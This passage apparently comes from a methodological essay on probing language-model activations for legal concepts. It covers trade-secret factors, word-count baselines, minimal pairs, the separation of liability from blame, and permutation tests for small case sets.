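*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with a long philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If carrying information about a concept is enough to represent it, a successful probe is direct evidence that a model represents the concept.

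However, this standard is easy to meet. Activations preserve most of the information in the text, as Harding notes, so a powerful enough classifier could probably recover almost anything from them that a reader could work out from the passage, just as it could from the passage itself. The readout view is more convincing as a claim about ease of access, because a linear probe can compute so little on its own. Belinkov accepts that probes, with good controls, can show how easily a classifier can extract a property.

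### Accuracy depends on the probe and its data

Belinkov breaks a probing result down into the model, its training data, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. Changing any of them can change the score. Suppose a probe for F16 is 87.8% accurate. Whether that is impressive depends on how well a lawyer would do, a classifier using only the words, and the same probe on a model with random weights. Probes can recover a good deal even from random features, so 50% is often too low a baseline.

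According to *DirectProbe* (2021), the choice of optimiser and the probe's starting weights can obscure what the activations contain. The paper recommends examining the activations directly, for example by measuring the distance between regions with different labels.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe could find a property that the model had no use for. They trained sentence encoders, which turn sentences into vectors, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some encoders, they used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They trained other encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs, and then fitted probes to both sets of vectors to tell past tense from present. They repeated the experiment with singular subjects and singular objects.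 For one type of encoder, the probes' accuracies were:

| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary pairs | Encoder trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes found each property almost as well when it was useless for the task as when it was useful, and guessing would score only 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. With random word vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell from about 82% to 61%. Even then, keeping tense constant during training made little difference.

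The control was imperfect because the researchers' automatic method for sorting sentences by tense matched the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. Some present-tense sentences probably remained. An experiment with artificial strings avoided this problem. The model had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe still detected it well above chance, though less well in smaller encoders. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from probe accuracy which information a model relies on, and that a failed probe can be more meaningful than a successful one.

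Their encoders were small and had one narrow task. A large language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and nearly every property of language is relevant to that. But the argument still applies to the narrower tasks that interest lawyers. A model might encode the fact that a laboratory could identify the pump's polymer blend, because this helps it predict the next sentence, and then not use that information when answering a question about liability.

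*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) reports a related mismatch in the language model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning as it evaluated nested true-or-false expressions step by step. A probe could still recover a step's result long after the model had finished that step. But how cleanly the activations for true and false separated, measured with a method that needs no trained probe, changed over time. The separation peaked just before the model wrote the result, then fell, and rose again when a later step depended on that result.

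### Why an intervention may be necessary

Training a probe uses the model's activations and the researcher's labels, but not the model's output. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing, and describes two experiments with different results. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations, and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust activations, which made the model better at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects. Models seem to use some decodable properties and not others.

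Beckmann and Queloz give a more general reason for doubt, which is that any model that predicts text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with what the text is about. We should therefore expect a model that predicts the text of trade-secret cases well to have a variable that tracks reverse engineering, and finding one does not show that it works as a concept. On some theories of concepts, the variable must also help cause the model's successful behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly criticises probing for relying on correlations with the input rather than on what the activations do later in the system.

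How much this matters depends on the purpose of the probe. A successful probe for F16 is not enough to support a firm's claim that its model considered reverse engineering when assessing a case. But the same probe could help a lawyer search thousands of documents for passages with F16, whether or not the model uses the information.

### Concepts with several parts

The composition view draws on work outside law. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues against assuming that only one kind of network component carries representations, or that all representations have the same format.

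*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* adds that probing usually finds a concept, such as "cat", rather than a proposition, such as "the cat sat on the mat". Legal findings are propositions. Suppose the pump manufacturer has two secrets, its polymer blend and its customer list. A laboratory could identify the blend from the pump, but not the customers. A high F16 score for the whole passage would not show which secret was open to reverse engineering. Feng and colleagues (2024) partly address this with a method that recovers whole statements, such as "Greg lives in Italy".

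Concepts that can apply for any of several reasons are also hard to represent with a single direction. Suppose the manufacturer uses the blend in both a pump and a valve, and the model has a separate direction for each of four facts: the pump is on sale, tests on the pump reveal the blend, the valve is on sale, and tests on the valve reveal the blend. A direction that combines these four directions adds a fixed amount to the score for each fact, say $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ respectively.

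| Facts that are true | Does F16 apply? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is on sale, and tests on the pump reveal the blend | Yes | $a + b$ |
| The valve is on sale, and tests on the valve reveal the blend | Yes | $c + d$ |
| The pump is on sale, but only tests on the valve reveal the blend | No | $a + d$ |
| The valve is on sale, but only tests on the pump reveal the blend | No | $b + c$ |

The two positive passages' scores have the same total as the two negative passages' scores, so no choice of weights can rank both positives above both negatives and sort all four correctly. This argument fails if the model computes whether F16 applies and stores the result along another direction, and only experiments can determine whether it does.

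Chun and colleagues also tested Ministral on a task that resembles a statutory test. The model compared details from a description of an applicant, such as age and income, against thresholds and combined the results using "and" and "or". The activations for met and unmet criteria separated most clearly around the time the model evaluated each criterion, and again when it combined that criterion with another. A direction fitted at one point in the text might therefore capture one element of a legal test and miss the others.

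If two lawyers disagree about what a legal standard such as reasonable care requires, a direction fitted to the average of their labels may match neither lawyer's understanding of it.

### Harding's criteria applied to F16

Harding gives three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property in a sense that helps explain how the model performs a task: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses this information for the task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. She offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. To apply them to F16, suppose the task is to read a passage about the pump and answer whether a competitor could learn the blend by examining the pump.

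A successful probe meets the information criterion. Harding measures success by cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log_2 p$ when measured in bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Let $H(Z)$ be the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and $L$ the probe's expected loss. The information that the activations $h$ carry about the label $Z$ is then at least

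$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - L.$$

If half the passages have F16, $H(Z)$ is one bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about F16. A poor probe shows very little about how much information the activations carry, because a better one might extract more. This criterion favours the readout view, although the result still depends on the choice of passages, as the measurement view implies.

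The use criterion favours the intervention view. Researchers would change the activation so that probes became less certain about F16, keep other information the same, and check whether the answer got worse in the expected way. If the model was 95% confident that a competitor could learn the blend, its confidence should fall towards 50%. If it could instead no longer identify who made the pump, the intervention probably damaged other information. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for how the model's later layers read the activation. She therefore requires every plausible successful probe to become less certain, which partly answers the measurement view's concern about relying on one probe.

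It can be hard to keep everything else the same. Because F25 implies F16, removing F16 while leaving F25 would make the information in the activation contradictory. One solution Harding mentions for correlated properties is to test them on examples that have one property but not the other, which here means passages with F16 but not F25.

The misrepresentation criterion concerns whether a model's error can be explained by its misrepresenting a fact. Suppose a passage says that no test on the finished pump could reveal the blend, but the model answers that a competitor could learn it. Researchers would move the F16 information towards the correct label and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer improved, misrepresentation of F16 would explain the error; otherwise, the model might have registered the fact correctly but misapplied it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*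 (2025) describes a similar error in a small network that compares inputs. Part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, which may help to explain the wrong output.

The test for misrepresentation also needs an intervention, so this criterion again favours the intervention view. It also creates a problem for some informational theories. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. If representation were the same as information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Looser definitions of information avoid the problem.

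None of the criteria requires the information to lie along a single direction, so they are compatible with the composition view. But the test for misrepresentation requires a correct label, which is difficult to assign when the legal standard is contested. Harding allows the label to be a probability, so researchers could record 0.7 if seven out of ten lawyers thought the firm took reasonable care. This label would show how far the lawyers disagreed, but not which element they disagreed about.

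*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts almost the same information criterion and something close to the use criterion, but rejects the misrepresentation criterion because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task. These objections matter less in legal work, where a lawyer usually has a particular task in mind and wants to know why the model got it wrong.

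### Four questions that divide the views

Most of the arguments for these views concern language models or neural networks in general. Extending them to law gives different predictions on four questions:

| Question | Readout view | Measurement view | Intervention view | Composition view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the probe read the concept or its wording? | It should agree with experts on newly worded passages. | Its accuracy should fall once the wording no longer gives away the label. | Accuracy cannot settle this. Changing the direction should change the answer however the passage is worded. | It should recognise typical cases but miss exceptions. |
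| Could the result be chance? | This is unlikely if the probe works on unseen passages. | This is a serious risk when cases are few, and probes may also do well on shuffled labels. | A chance direction should affect the output no more than a random one. | The risk is greater for complex concepts, because each combination of elements needs its own examples. |
| Is one direction enough? | It should often be enough for a useful readout. | The direction should vary with the probe and the passages. | It is enough if changing it alone has the expected effect. | Elements and exceptions should need several directions. |
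| Does the model use what the probe finds? | This is a separate question, and the readout is useful either way. | A high score should be a poor guide. | The model should use some decodable concepts and not others. | The model may use some elements of a concept and ignore others. |

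## Does the probe read the legal concept or the wording?

The probes that Zhang and Ashley fitted to trade-secret passages ranked them almost perfectly, but a classifier that only counted words did almost as well. A probe for "the information could be reverse-engineered" may therefore respond to the legal fact, to phrases such as "take apart", or to both, and high scores on these passages don't show which. Texts that contain only one of the two, the legal fact or its usual wording, would provide better evidence.

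### The test of 26 trade-secret factors

Real trade-secret cases usually involve several factors at once. To study them one at a time, Zhang and Ashley used generated passages of two to four sentences, each meant to express one CATO factor. Tencent's Hy3 wrote the passages, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled them. The researchers kept a passage only if the labels confirmed its intended factor and if any other factor in it followed from that one. This left 6,992 passages with a factor, between 217 and 324 per factor, and 901 with none.

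The human check of 220 passages covered eight for each factor and twelve with no factor. It is better evidence for the accuracy of the labels overall than for any single factor, because if 10% of one factor's labels were wrong, a sample of eight would contain no errors 43% of the time.

The passages vary in industry, type of information and narrative style. Four published examples of F19 (no security measures) concern a biotech supplier network, a chemical formula, aerospace components and textile pricing, but three of them contain the words "on a shared drive with no access controls". Zhang and Ashley may have picked similar examples to make the change of industry easy to see. If the whole corpus is this repetitive, a classifier that only counts words would easily identify the factor in a passage.

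The probes on full activations had best-layer AUCs of at least 0.998, and Zhang and Ashley then tested how few SAE features could do the same job. For each factor, they ranked features by how well they separated the training passages, fitted a new classifier to the best one or the best five, and scored it on the test passages. At the middle of the three layers, the mean AUCs over the 26 factors were:

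| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Random features are a weak baseline because some of those drawn were inactive, and a feature that is zero for every passage cannot rank the passages. Still, for many factors, a single feature out of tens of thousands does nearly as well as the full activation.

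Other factors need several features. For F14, which applies when the defendant used materials under confidentiality restrictions, the best single feature scored between 0.861 and 0.911, depending on the model. Using five features raised the score to at least 0.965. F14 combines a restriction with a use, so it may need features for both. However, passages that express F14 in several ways would produce the same pattern.

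The middle of the three layers most often gave the best single feature, but only for 11 or 12 of the 26 factors in each model. The choice of layer made little difference, as the best layer's median advantage over the next best was 0.011. Zhang and Ashley picked each factor's best layer using the test passages, which makes the best-layer scores slightly too high. This doesn't affect the scores in the table, which all come from a layer fixed in advance.

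The selected features were also fairly stable. When the researchers resampled the training passages for Qwen3-8B, 22 of the 26 factors had an average overlap of at least 0.6 between their sets of five features. Overlap is the number of features two sets share divided by the number of distinct features across both, so two sets that share four of their five features have an overlap of 0.67. For each of the other four factors, ten rounds of resampling selected only eight or nine distinct features in total, and the AUCs stayed high.

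### Why counting words works so well

The word classifier used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts each word or pair of adjacent words in a passage and gives more weight to those that few passages contain. A common version of the weight is

$$\text{count of the word in the passage} \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{number of passages}}{\text{number of passages containing the word}}\right).$$

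If 10 passages in 1,000 contain "disassemble" and 900 contain "company", each "disassemble" counts for 4.6 and each "company" for 0.1. A linear classifier then learns which words favour a factor. It has no information about what the words mean, yet its test AUC was near-perfect.

A probe on averaged activations can work in much the same way. Suppose that each word $t$ always had the same vector $e_t$, and that it made up a share $f_t$ of the passage. The average activation would be $\bar h = \sum_t f_t e_t$, and the probe's score would be

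$$w \cdot \bar h = \sum_t f_t\,(w \cdot e_t).$$

A linear probe on the model's embeddings, which don't yet reflect context, gives each word a fixed weight, $w \cdot e_t$, as a word-count classifier does. Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $e_t$ is the word's embedding. Later layers add context to the embedding without necessarily erasing it, so a probe on those layers may still be able to rely on individual words.

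Choosing a deeper layer does not reliably avoid this. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to identify the input token from its activation. The probes did worse at middle depths, partly recovered in later layers and declined again near the end. But the failures the paper attributes to wording were most common at those middle depths, so wording can apparently affect an activation even where a linear probe struggles to recover the word. Grammar may matter as well as vocabulary. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses separate probes for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and for its inflection, such as the past tense. Either kind of information could help a probe tell "the defendant reverse-engineered the pump" from "a competitor could reverse-engineer the pump".

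None of this shows that the models lack the legal concepts. A model that fully understood reverse-engineerability would get the same scores on these passages as one that only registered the vocabulary. The AUC cannot exceed 1, so the probe had no room to do visibly better than the word counts. Zhang and Ashley accept that their result shows factor information is readable but does not separate it from the wording that expresses it.

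### What the scores show about F16 and F25

The choice of negatives also limits the evidence. Zhang and Ashley left F25 passages (actual reverse engineering) out of the negatives for F16 (possible reverse engineering), and most of the remaining negatives were about other matters, such as bribes or confidentiality agreements. A probe that responded to any mention of taking products apart could therefore score close to 1 on F16.

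F25 is a harder test because its negatives include the F16 passages. There are on average about 135 test passages per factor, which would make the F16 passages about 3.5% of the negatives for F25. A probe that ranked every other negative correctly but had to guess between F25 and F16 would have an AUC of

$$1 - 0.035 \times 0.5 \approx 0.98.$$

The full-activation probes did better, scoring at least 0.998. Even if all their ranking errors involved F16 passages, they would still have ranked F25 passages above F16 passages about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.002/0.035 \approx 0.94$). So the activations distinguish reverse engineering that happened from reverse engineering that was merely possible, at least as worded in these passages. The distinction may still come from words such as "could".

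The single-feature scores do not support the same conclusion. The feature that F16 and F25 share in Qwen3-1.7B could score 0.98 on the F25 test even if it responded equally to both. Zhang and Ashley suggest that it responds to both questions about the same activity. In the same model, F20 (known to competitors) shares a feature with F24 (available from public sources). In the other two models, F24 shares a feature with F27 (disclosed in a public forum) instead. Each pair seems to share a broader topic, such as "taking products apart" or "information that is already out".

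### Comparing probes with text-only classifiers

A text-only baseline is most useful when its accuracy is low enough for a probe to improve on it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) classified text into ten emotions, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe was 63.6% accurate, but word counts alone reached 54.6%. A probe on the embeddings reached 54.5%, which fits the algebra above. The model's later processing therefore added about nine points. Training on shuffled labels gave 10.6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the probe's success, but this control does not rule out vocabulary.

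The word-count baseline works better for some concepts than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), it reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, both of which tend to have distinctive vocabulary. It did less well on sentiment, where negation can reverse a word's meaning, as in "not bad". Legal factors probably differ in the same way. Bribing an employee (F2) has distinctive vocabulary, but the absence of security measures (F19) is often expressed by negating words used to describe good security.

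A baseline also needs to be trained on as many labelled examples as the probe it is compared with. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count baseline for toxicity had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Giving the baseline fewer examples than the probe would exaggerate the benefit of using activations.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found a clearer difference between the two methods. Its word-count classifier, trained on synthetic text, did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. Researchers could test the CATO factors the same way, by training both classifiers on the generated passages and then testing them unchanged on passages from a different source. If the word-count classifier's accuracy fell and the probe's did not, the probe would have to be using something more general than the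 vocabulary of the training passages.

The best text-only classifier may use less obvious features than whole words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried single words, words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. Character sequences worked best and became the baseline. The paper also trained the classifiers on 450 prompts from one collection and tested them on 2,474 from elsewhere.

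Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that some positives and negatives in their legal study also differ in length. If passages with a factor tend to be longer because they have an extra fact to explain, a probe could separate them by length without using that fact. A length-only classifier would show how well length alone predicts the label. Matching each positive with a negative of about the same length would address the problem.

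### Knives, batons and criminal charges

An older study, *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022), shows how much unfamiliar wording can matter. It tested models that predict the criminal charge from the facts of a Chinese case. Chinese judges commonly divide a crime into four elements, all of which must be present for a conviction: the offender, the interest harmed, the conduct and the mental state.

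Two law graduates labelled the sentences of 685 cases by element of the crime, and the researchers fitted linear probes to each model's sentence vectors. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true instances found. On corruption cases, the probe on BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 62.0% after BERT was trained to predict charges, compared with 25.5% for random labels. The probe on BERT without this training scored higher, at 67.0%. An and colleagues explain that the ordinary meaning of a sentence is often enough to identify the element. For example, anyone can tell that a phrase about a car hitting something describes conduct, without knowing any criminal law. So although the probes could detect the elements, the results do not show that training on charges taught the model legal theory.

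The researchers next changed the facts in 200 cases of forcible seizure of property, which becomes robbery under Chinese law if the offender is armed. They added that the defendant had either a baton or a knife, which is much more common in such cases. Either addition should have changed the predicted charge. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the charge stayed the same, so lower is better.

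| Model | Armed with a baton | Armed with a knife |
|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| FewShot | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| BiLSTM | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| BERT | 88.0% | 14.5% |
| Lawformer | 84.0% | 48.0% |

The baton cases suggest that BERT had mostly learned about knives rather than the rule about weapons, which a test using only knives would have missed. When the researchers turned thefts into robberies by adding violence, BERT kept the old charge in 26.0% of cases with a switchblade but 88.0% with pepper spray. A legal probe could fail in the same way. If most training passages for F19 mention shared drives and passwords, the test set should include a passage about a formula pinned to a noticeboard.

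The models also tended to predict a charge even when the facts were incomplete. BERT predicted the same charge 92.0% of the time after the researchers removed every sentence about the offender, and 70.4% of the time after they removed the sentences about the conduct. This may partly reflect a bias toward predicting guilt, since the researchers could find only 462 innocent cases to add to the whole dataset and the models had therefore seen few acquittals.

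Ho (2024), in *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations*, looked for legal concepts without training a probe. The study compared Mistral 7B with two versions of SaulLM, which is Mistral 7B further trained on legal text. It measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when updating the current one. For four of the seven legal concepts, legal training rarely changed the average share of attention going to the relevant words by more than one percentage point. In the phrase "notice of retrenchment" (notice of redundancy), it changed the attention to "notice" and "of" but not to the three tokens of "retrenchment".

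Ho concludes from thin evidence that the patterns learned in legal training do not match the concepts as people define them. A model could gather the meaning of a phrase into the vector of one token, so that later tokens would not need to attend to every part of the phrase. The study also used only one text for each concept, so it could not separate attention to a concept from attention to particular words.

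### Minimal pairs for legal facts

Zhang and Ashley propose contrasting passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording similar. In one, someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. Another describes an access restriction with no legal significance, such as a rule that keeps staff out of a clean room to avoid dust. These passages are hard negatives because they use the vocabulary of a factor that does not apply.

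Minimal pairs take this further by changing only the deciding fact. The third pair below adapts an example from An and colleagues, who write that under Chinese law, misappropriation of funds requires that the offender had not returned the money before the investigation.

| Positive text | Negative text | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| The blend was reverse-engineered by the defendant within a week. | The blend could be reverse-engineered by the defendant within a week. | Did the defendant actually reverse-engineer the information (F25)? |
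| The plaintiff, not the landlord, locked the room that held the formula. | The landlord, not the plaintiff, locked the room that held the formula. | Did the plaintiff take security measures (F6)? |
| The manager did not pay back the money before the investigation. | The manager did not pay back the money after the investigation. | Does the sentence describe the conduct required for misappropriation? |

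The two texts about the locked room contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that counts single words must give them the same score, though one that counts word pairs can still tell them apart. The pair about repayment reproduces a mistake that An and colleagues found in Lawformer, a model trained on Chinese cases. Lawformer associated unpaid money with misappropriation even when the failure to pay came after the investigation had started and no longer mattered to the charge.

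In the pair about reverse engineering, the only change is from "was" to "could be", so a probe trained on many such pairs could learn to treat "could" as a sign that F25 is absent. The pairs should therefore be used to test a probe trained on other passages, and they should include cases where the cue is misleading. For example, "The defendant could show the court the pump it had reverse-engineered" contains "could" but still has F25. It also helps to include paraphrases that change the words but keep the fact. If the probe's score changes more with the wording than with the fact, it is a poor measure of the fact.

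The natural score for minimal pairs is the share in which the probe scores the positive text higher than the negative one. Guessing would get 50%. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) scored probes this way on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and compared them with the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. The probes' accuracy ranged from 13.4% below that of the probabilities to 6.9% above it, and the probes did better relative to the probabilities in larger models. If legal pairs behave similarly, a failure on Qwen3-1.7B would be weak evidence that a probe would fail on a model a hundred times its size.

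Negation needs its own control because adding "not" changes the number of tokens as well as the meaning. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) compared harmful statements with their negations, then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". It used contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for scores that are consistent when a statement is followed by "Yes" and by "No". Of the 16 models tested, the replacement worsened scores only for those whose activations had consistently separated harmful from safe statements. This suggests that the better scores depended on the negation, not just the extra token. A legal version could compare "the firm did not restrict access" with "the firm did ttt restrict access", although the nonsense word might also lower scores by disrupting the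 sentence.

### Testing on real opinions

As a next step, Zhang and Ashley suggest applying their readouts, without retraining, to full judicial opinions and case files, where the facts may be disputed and scattered over many pages, and several factors may apply at once. They also recommend reporting how many detections are correct and how many true cases the readout misses at a fixed cut-off. A lawyer would need to know both before relying on the readout.

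The wording problem remains with real opinions. A judge who finds F16 will often write that competitors could reverse-engineer the product, and a probe can detect that sentence from its wording alone. *How post training shapes legal representations*, a probing study of United States Supreme Court opinions, has the same problem because the justices often name the principles they apply. A stricter test would give the model only the statement of facts and take the labels from the court's analysis, which the model would not see. Even then, judges may select the facts that support their conclusion.

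*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* uses probes to predict which outcome a model is leaning toward while it reasons about a court case. The researchers determined the leaning by stopping the reasoning early. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token instead of weighting all tokens equally, could predict it even in highly ambiguous cases, while other types of probe failed. Because the probes predict the model's provisional verdict, their success does not show that the model represents any legal concept. The reasoning may also state the leaning outright ("the claimant's case looks stronger"), and a text-only classifier on the same reasoning would show how much the result depends on such statements.

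### Concepts that usually occur together

A probe that doesn't depend on exact wording can still detect the wrong concept. In real disputes, a defendant who signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4) usually also knew that the information was confidential (F21), so a direction fitted to real cases might not separate the two. Generated passages can include one such factor without the other, but their wording is more artificial.

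Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied a similar confusion outside law. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even when the conclusion is false. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid but has an implausible conclusion. The researchers built 1,280 arguments of this kind, half with plausible conclusions and half without, and asked ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters whether they were valid. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy was:

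| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Plausibility raised accuracy by 39.1 percentage points on valid arguments and lowered it by 30.5 percentage points on invalid ones. The content effect is the average size of these two changes, 0.348 as a proportion. It would be 0 if plausibility made no difference and 1 if it determined every answer.

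To test whether the activations also mixed validity with plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated a difference-of-means direction for validity from the arguments and another for plausibility from separate true and false statements. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. With a cosine of 0.5, moving an activation one unit along the plausibility direction changes its validity score by half a unit. Directions for two control concepts, harmlessness and whether one category contains another, had cosines with validity of only −0.17 to 0.13, so the overlap is unlikely to come just from the similar yes-or-no tasks.

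The researchers sorted the arguments by the model's answers, not by whether the arguments were valid, so part of the overlap could come from the model's mistakes. If the four groups in the table were equal in size, about 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. When the same model reasoned step by step, these shares would have been closer, at about 55% and 45%, but across all the models the overlap did not differ significantly between the two ways of prompting. The mistakes therefore probably don't explain all of the overlap.

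Across 57 combinations of models and prompts, the content effect was about 0.06 higher for each 0.1 increase in the cosine between the two directions. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations changed many judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction changed many judgements of plausibility. The researchers also steered Qwen2.5-32B with the difference between its average activations on the two tasks, which cut its content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. They suspect that the confusion comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises, but they did not test this.

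Liability and moral blame could be confused in the same way. They often go together, and a direction for "the defendant is liable" might partly measure how badly the defendant behaved. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not study law, so this is only an analogy, but the test would be straightforward. It needs cases in which the two concepts come apart, as they do under the rules of many American states:

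| | Blameworthy | Not blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Liable | A driver hits a pedestrian while texting. | A careful manufacturer sells a product with a hidden manufacturing defect that injures the buyer. |
| Not liable | A stranger watches a child drown and makes no attempt to help. | A careful driver hits a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. |

If 90% of the liable defendants in a test set were blameworthy and 90% of the others were not, a perfect detector of blame would be 90% accurate on liability. Its accuracy would fall to 50% if the set had equal numbers of defendants for each combination of liability and blame. The careful manufacturer is liable but not blameworthy, and the passive stranger is blameworthy but not liable, so a direction for liability should score the manufacturer above the stranger, and a direction for blame should do the reverse.

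## Can a probe's success be chance when cases are few?

Tests that separate liability from blame need cases where one is present without the other, and courts may have decided only a few. Cases are also scarce for most other legal questions. A probing study of United States Supreme Court opinions had just 49 cases, while a single activation contains thousands of numbers. With so many numbers and so few cases, a probe can fit its training labels perfectly even if the labels are unrelated to the activations.

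### Why 49 cases can fit any labels

Suppose each activation has 3,072 numbers, as in some models with about three billion parameters. Let $H$ be the matrix with one case's activation in each of its 49 rows, and let $y$ be the list of labels. A probe with weights $w$ fits the labels exactly if $Hw = y$, which is 49 equations in 3,072 unknowns. If the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, there is a solution for every possible $y$:

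$$w = H^\top (H H^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Multiplying both sides by $H$ gives $Hw = y$. For example, if two cases have activations $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ and labels 1 and 0, the weights $(1, 0, 0)$ fit the labels exactly. If the labels were 0 and 1, the weights $(0, 1, 0)$ would fit just as well. A probe could likewise fit 49 labels perfectly whether they were the weight of due process in each case, the docket numbers or the results of coin tosses. A perfect fit on the training cases is therefore no evidence that the model represents due process.

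Even with a larger dataset, a probe can fit its training examples by chance. If the activations have no special alignment, a flat boundary can separate the yes examples from the no examples under nearly any labelling until the number of examples approaches twice the number of coordinates. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, and Zhang and Ashley had 3,932 training passages, so a probe could probably have separated those passages under almost any labels. The evidence in their study therefore comes entirely from the test passages.

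Chun and colleagues' measure of separation partly avoids this. They calculated how few dimensions would be enough to separate true from false if the activations were projected onto random directions. Separating 49 unstructured activations with random labels would typically take about 25 dimensions, so a concept that needed only five would stand out.

### Cross-validation by case

When there are only 49 cases, setting aside a large test set leaves few for training. Cross-validation uses every case for testing, but never tests a probe on a case it was trained on. In the five-fold version, researchers divide the cases into five groups of nine or ten, train a probe on four groups and use it to predict the labels in the fifth. They repeat this with a new probe until each group has been the test set once.

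For graded labels, they then compare each grade $g_i$ with its prediction $\hat g_i$ and with the average grade $\bar g$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \hat g_i)^2}{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}.$$

A least-squares probe with a constant term cannot have an $R^2$ below 0 on its training cases, because setting its weights to zero would give the average grade as every prediction, for an $R^2$ of 0. On held-out cases, $R^2$ can be negative. Suppose three held-out opinions have due-process grades of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the probe predicts 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.25, compared with 0.18 for predicting the average of the three grades each time, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.25/0.18 \approx -0.39$.

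A probe that ignored the activations and predicted each of the 49 grades to be the average of the other 48 would have an $R^2$ of $1 - (49/48)^2 \approx -0.04$. An $R^2$ of 0 is therefore only a rough guide to what chance would produce.

All passages from a case should go in the same group. Suppose researchers take 20 passages from each of the 49 opinions and give each passage its opinion's label. They have 980 passages but only 49 independent labels. If they assigned passages to groups at random, a typical test passage would have about 15 others from its own opinion in the training set. The probe could then predict the label by matching the parties' names or the judge's style to those training passages. Opinions from different stages of the same dispute should also stay together, since they share most of their facts.

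### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates how well the same procedure would do if the labels were unrelated to the activations:

1. Calculate the cross-validated score with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases, leaving the activations alone.
3. Repeat the whole procedure with the shuffled labels, including any choice of layer or ridge strength, and record the score.
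4. Do this many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as well as the true labels.

If $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that did at least as well, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}.$$

Suppose the true labels give an $R^2$ of 0.12, and 14 of the 999 shuffles give an $R^2$ at least that high. The p-value is then $15/1000 = 0.015$.

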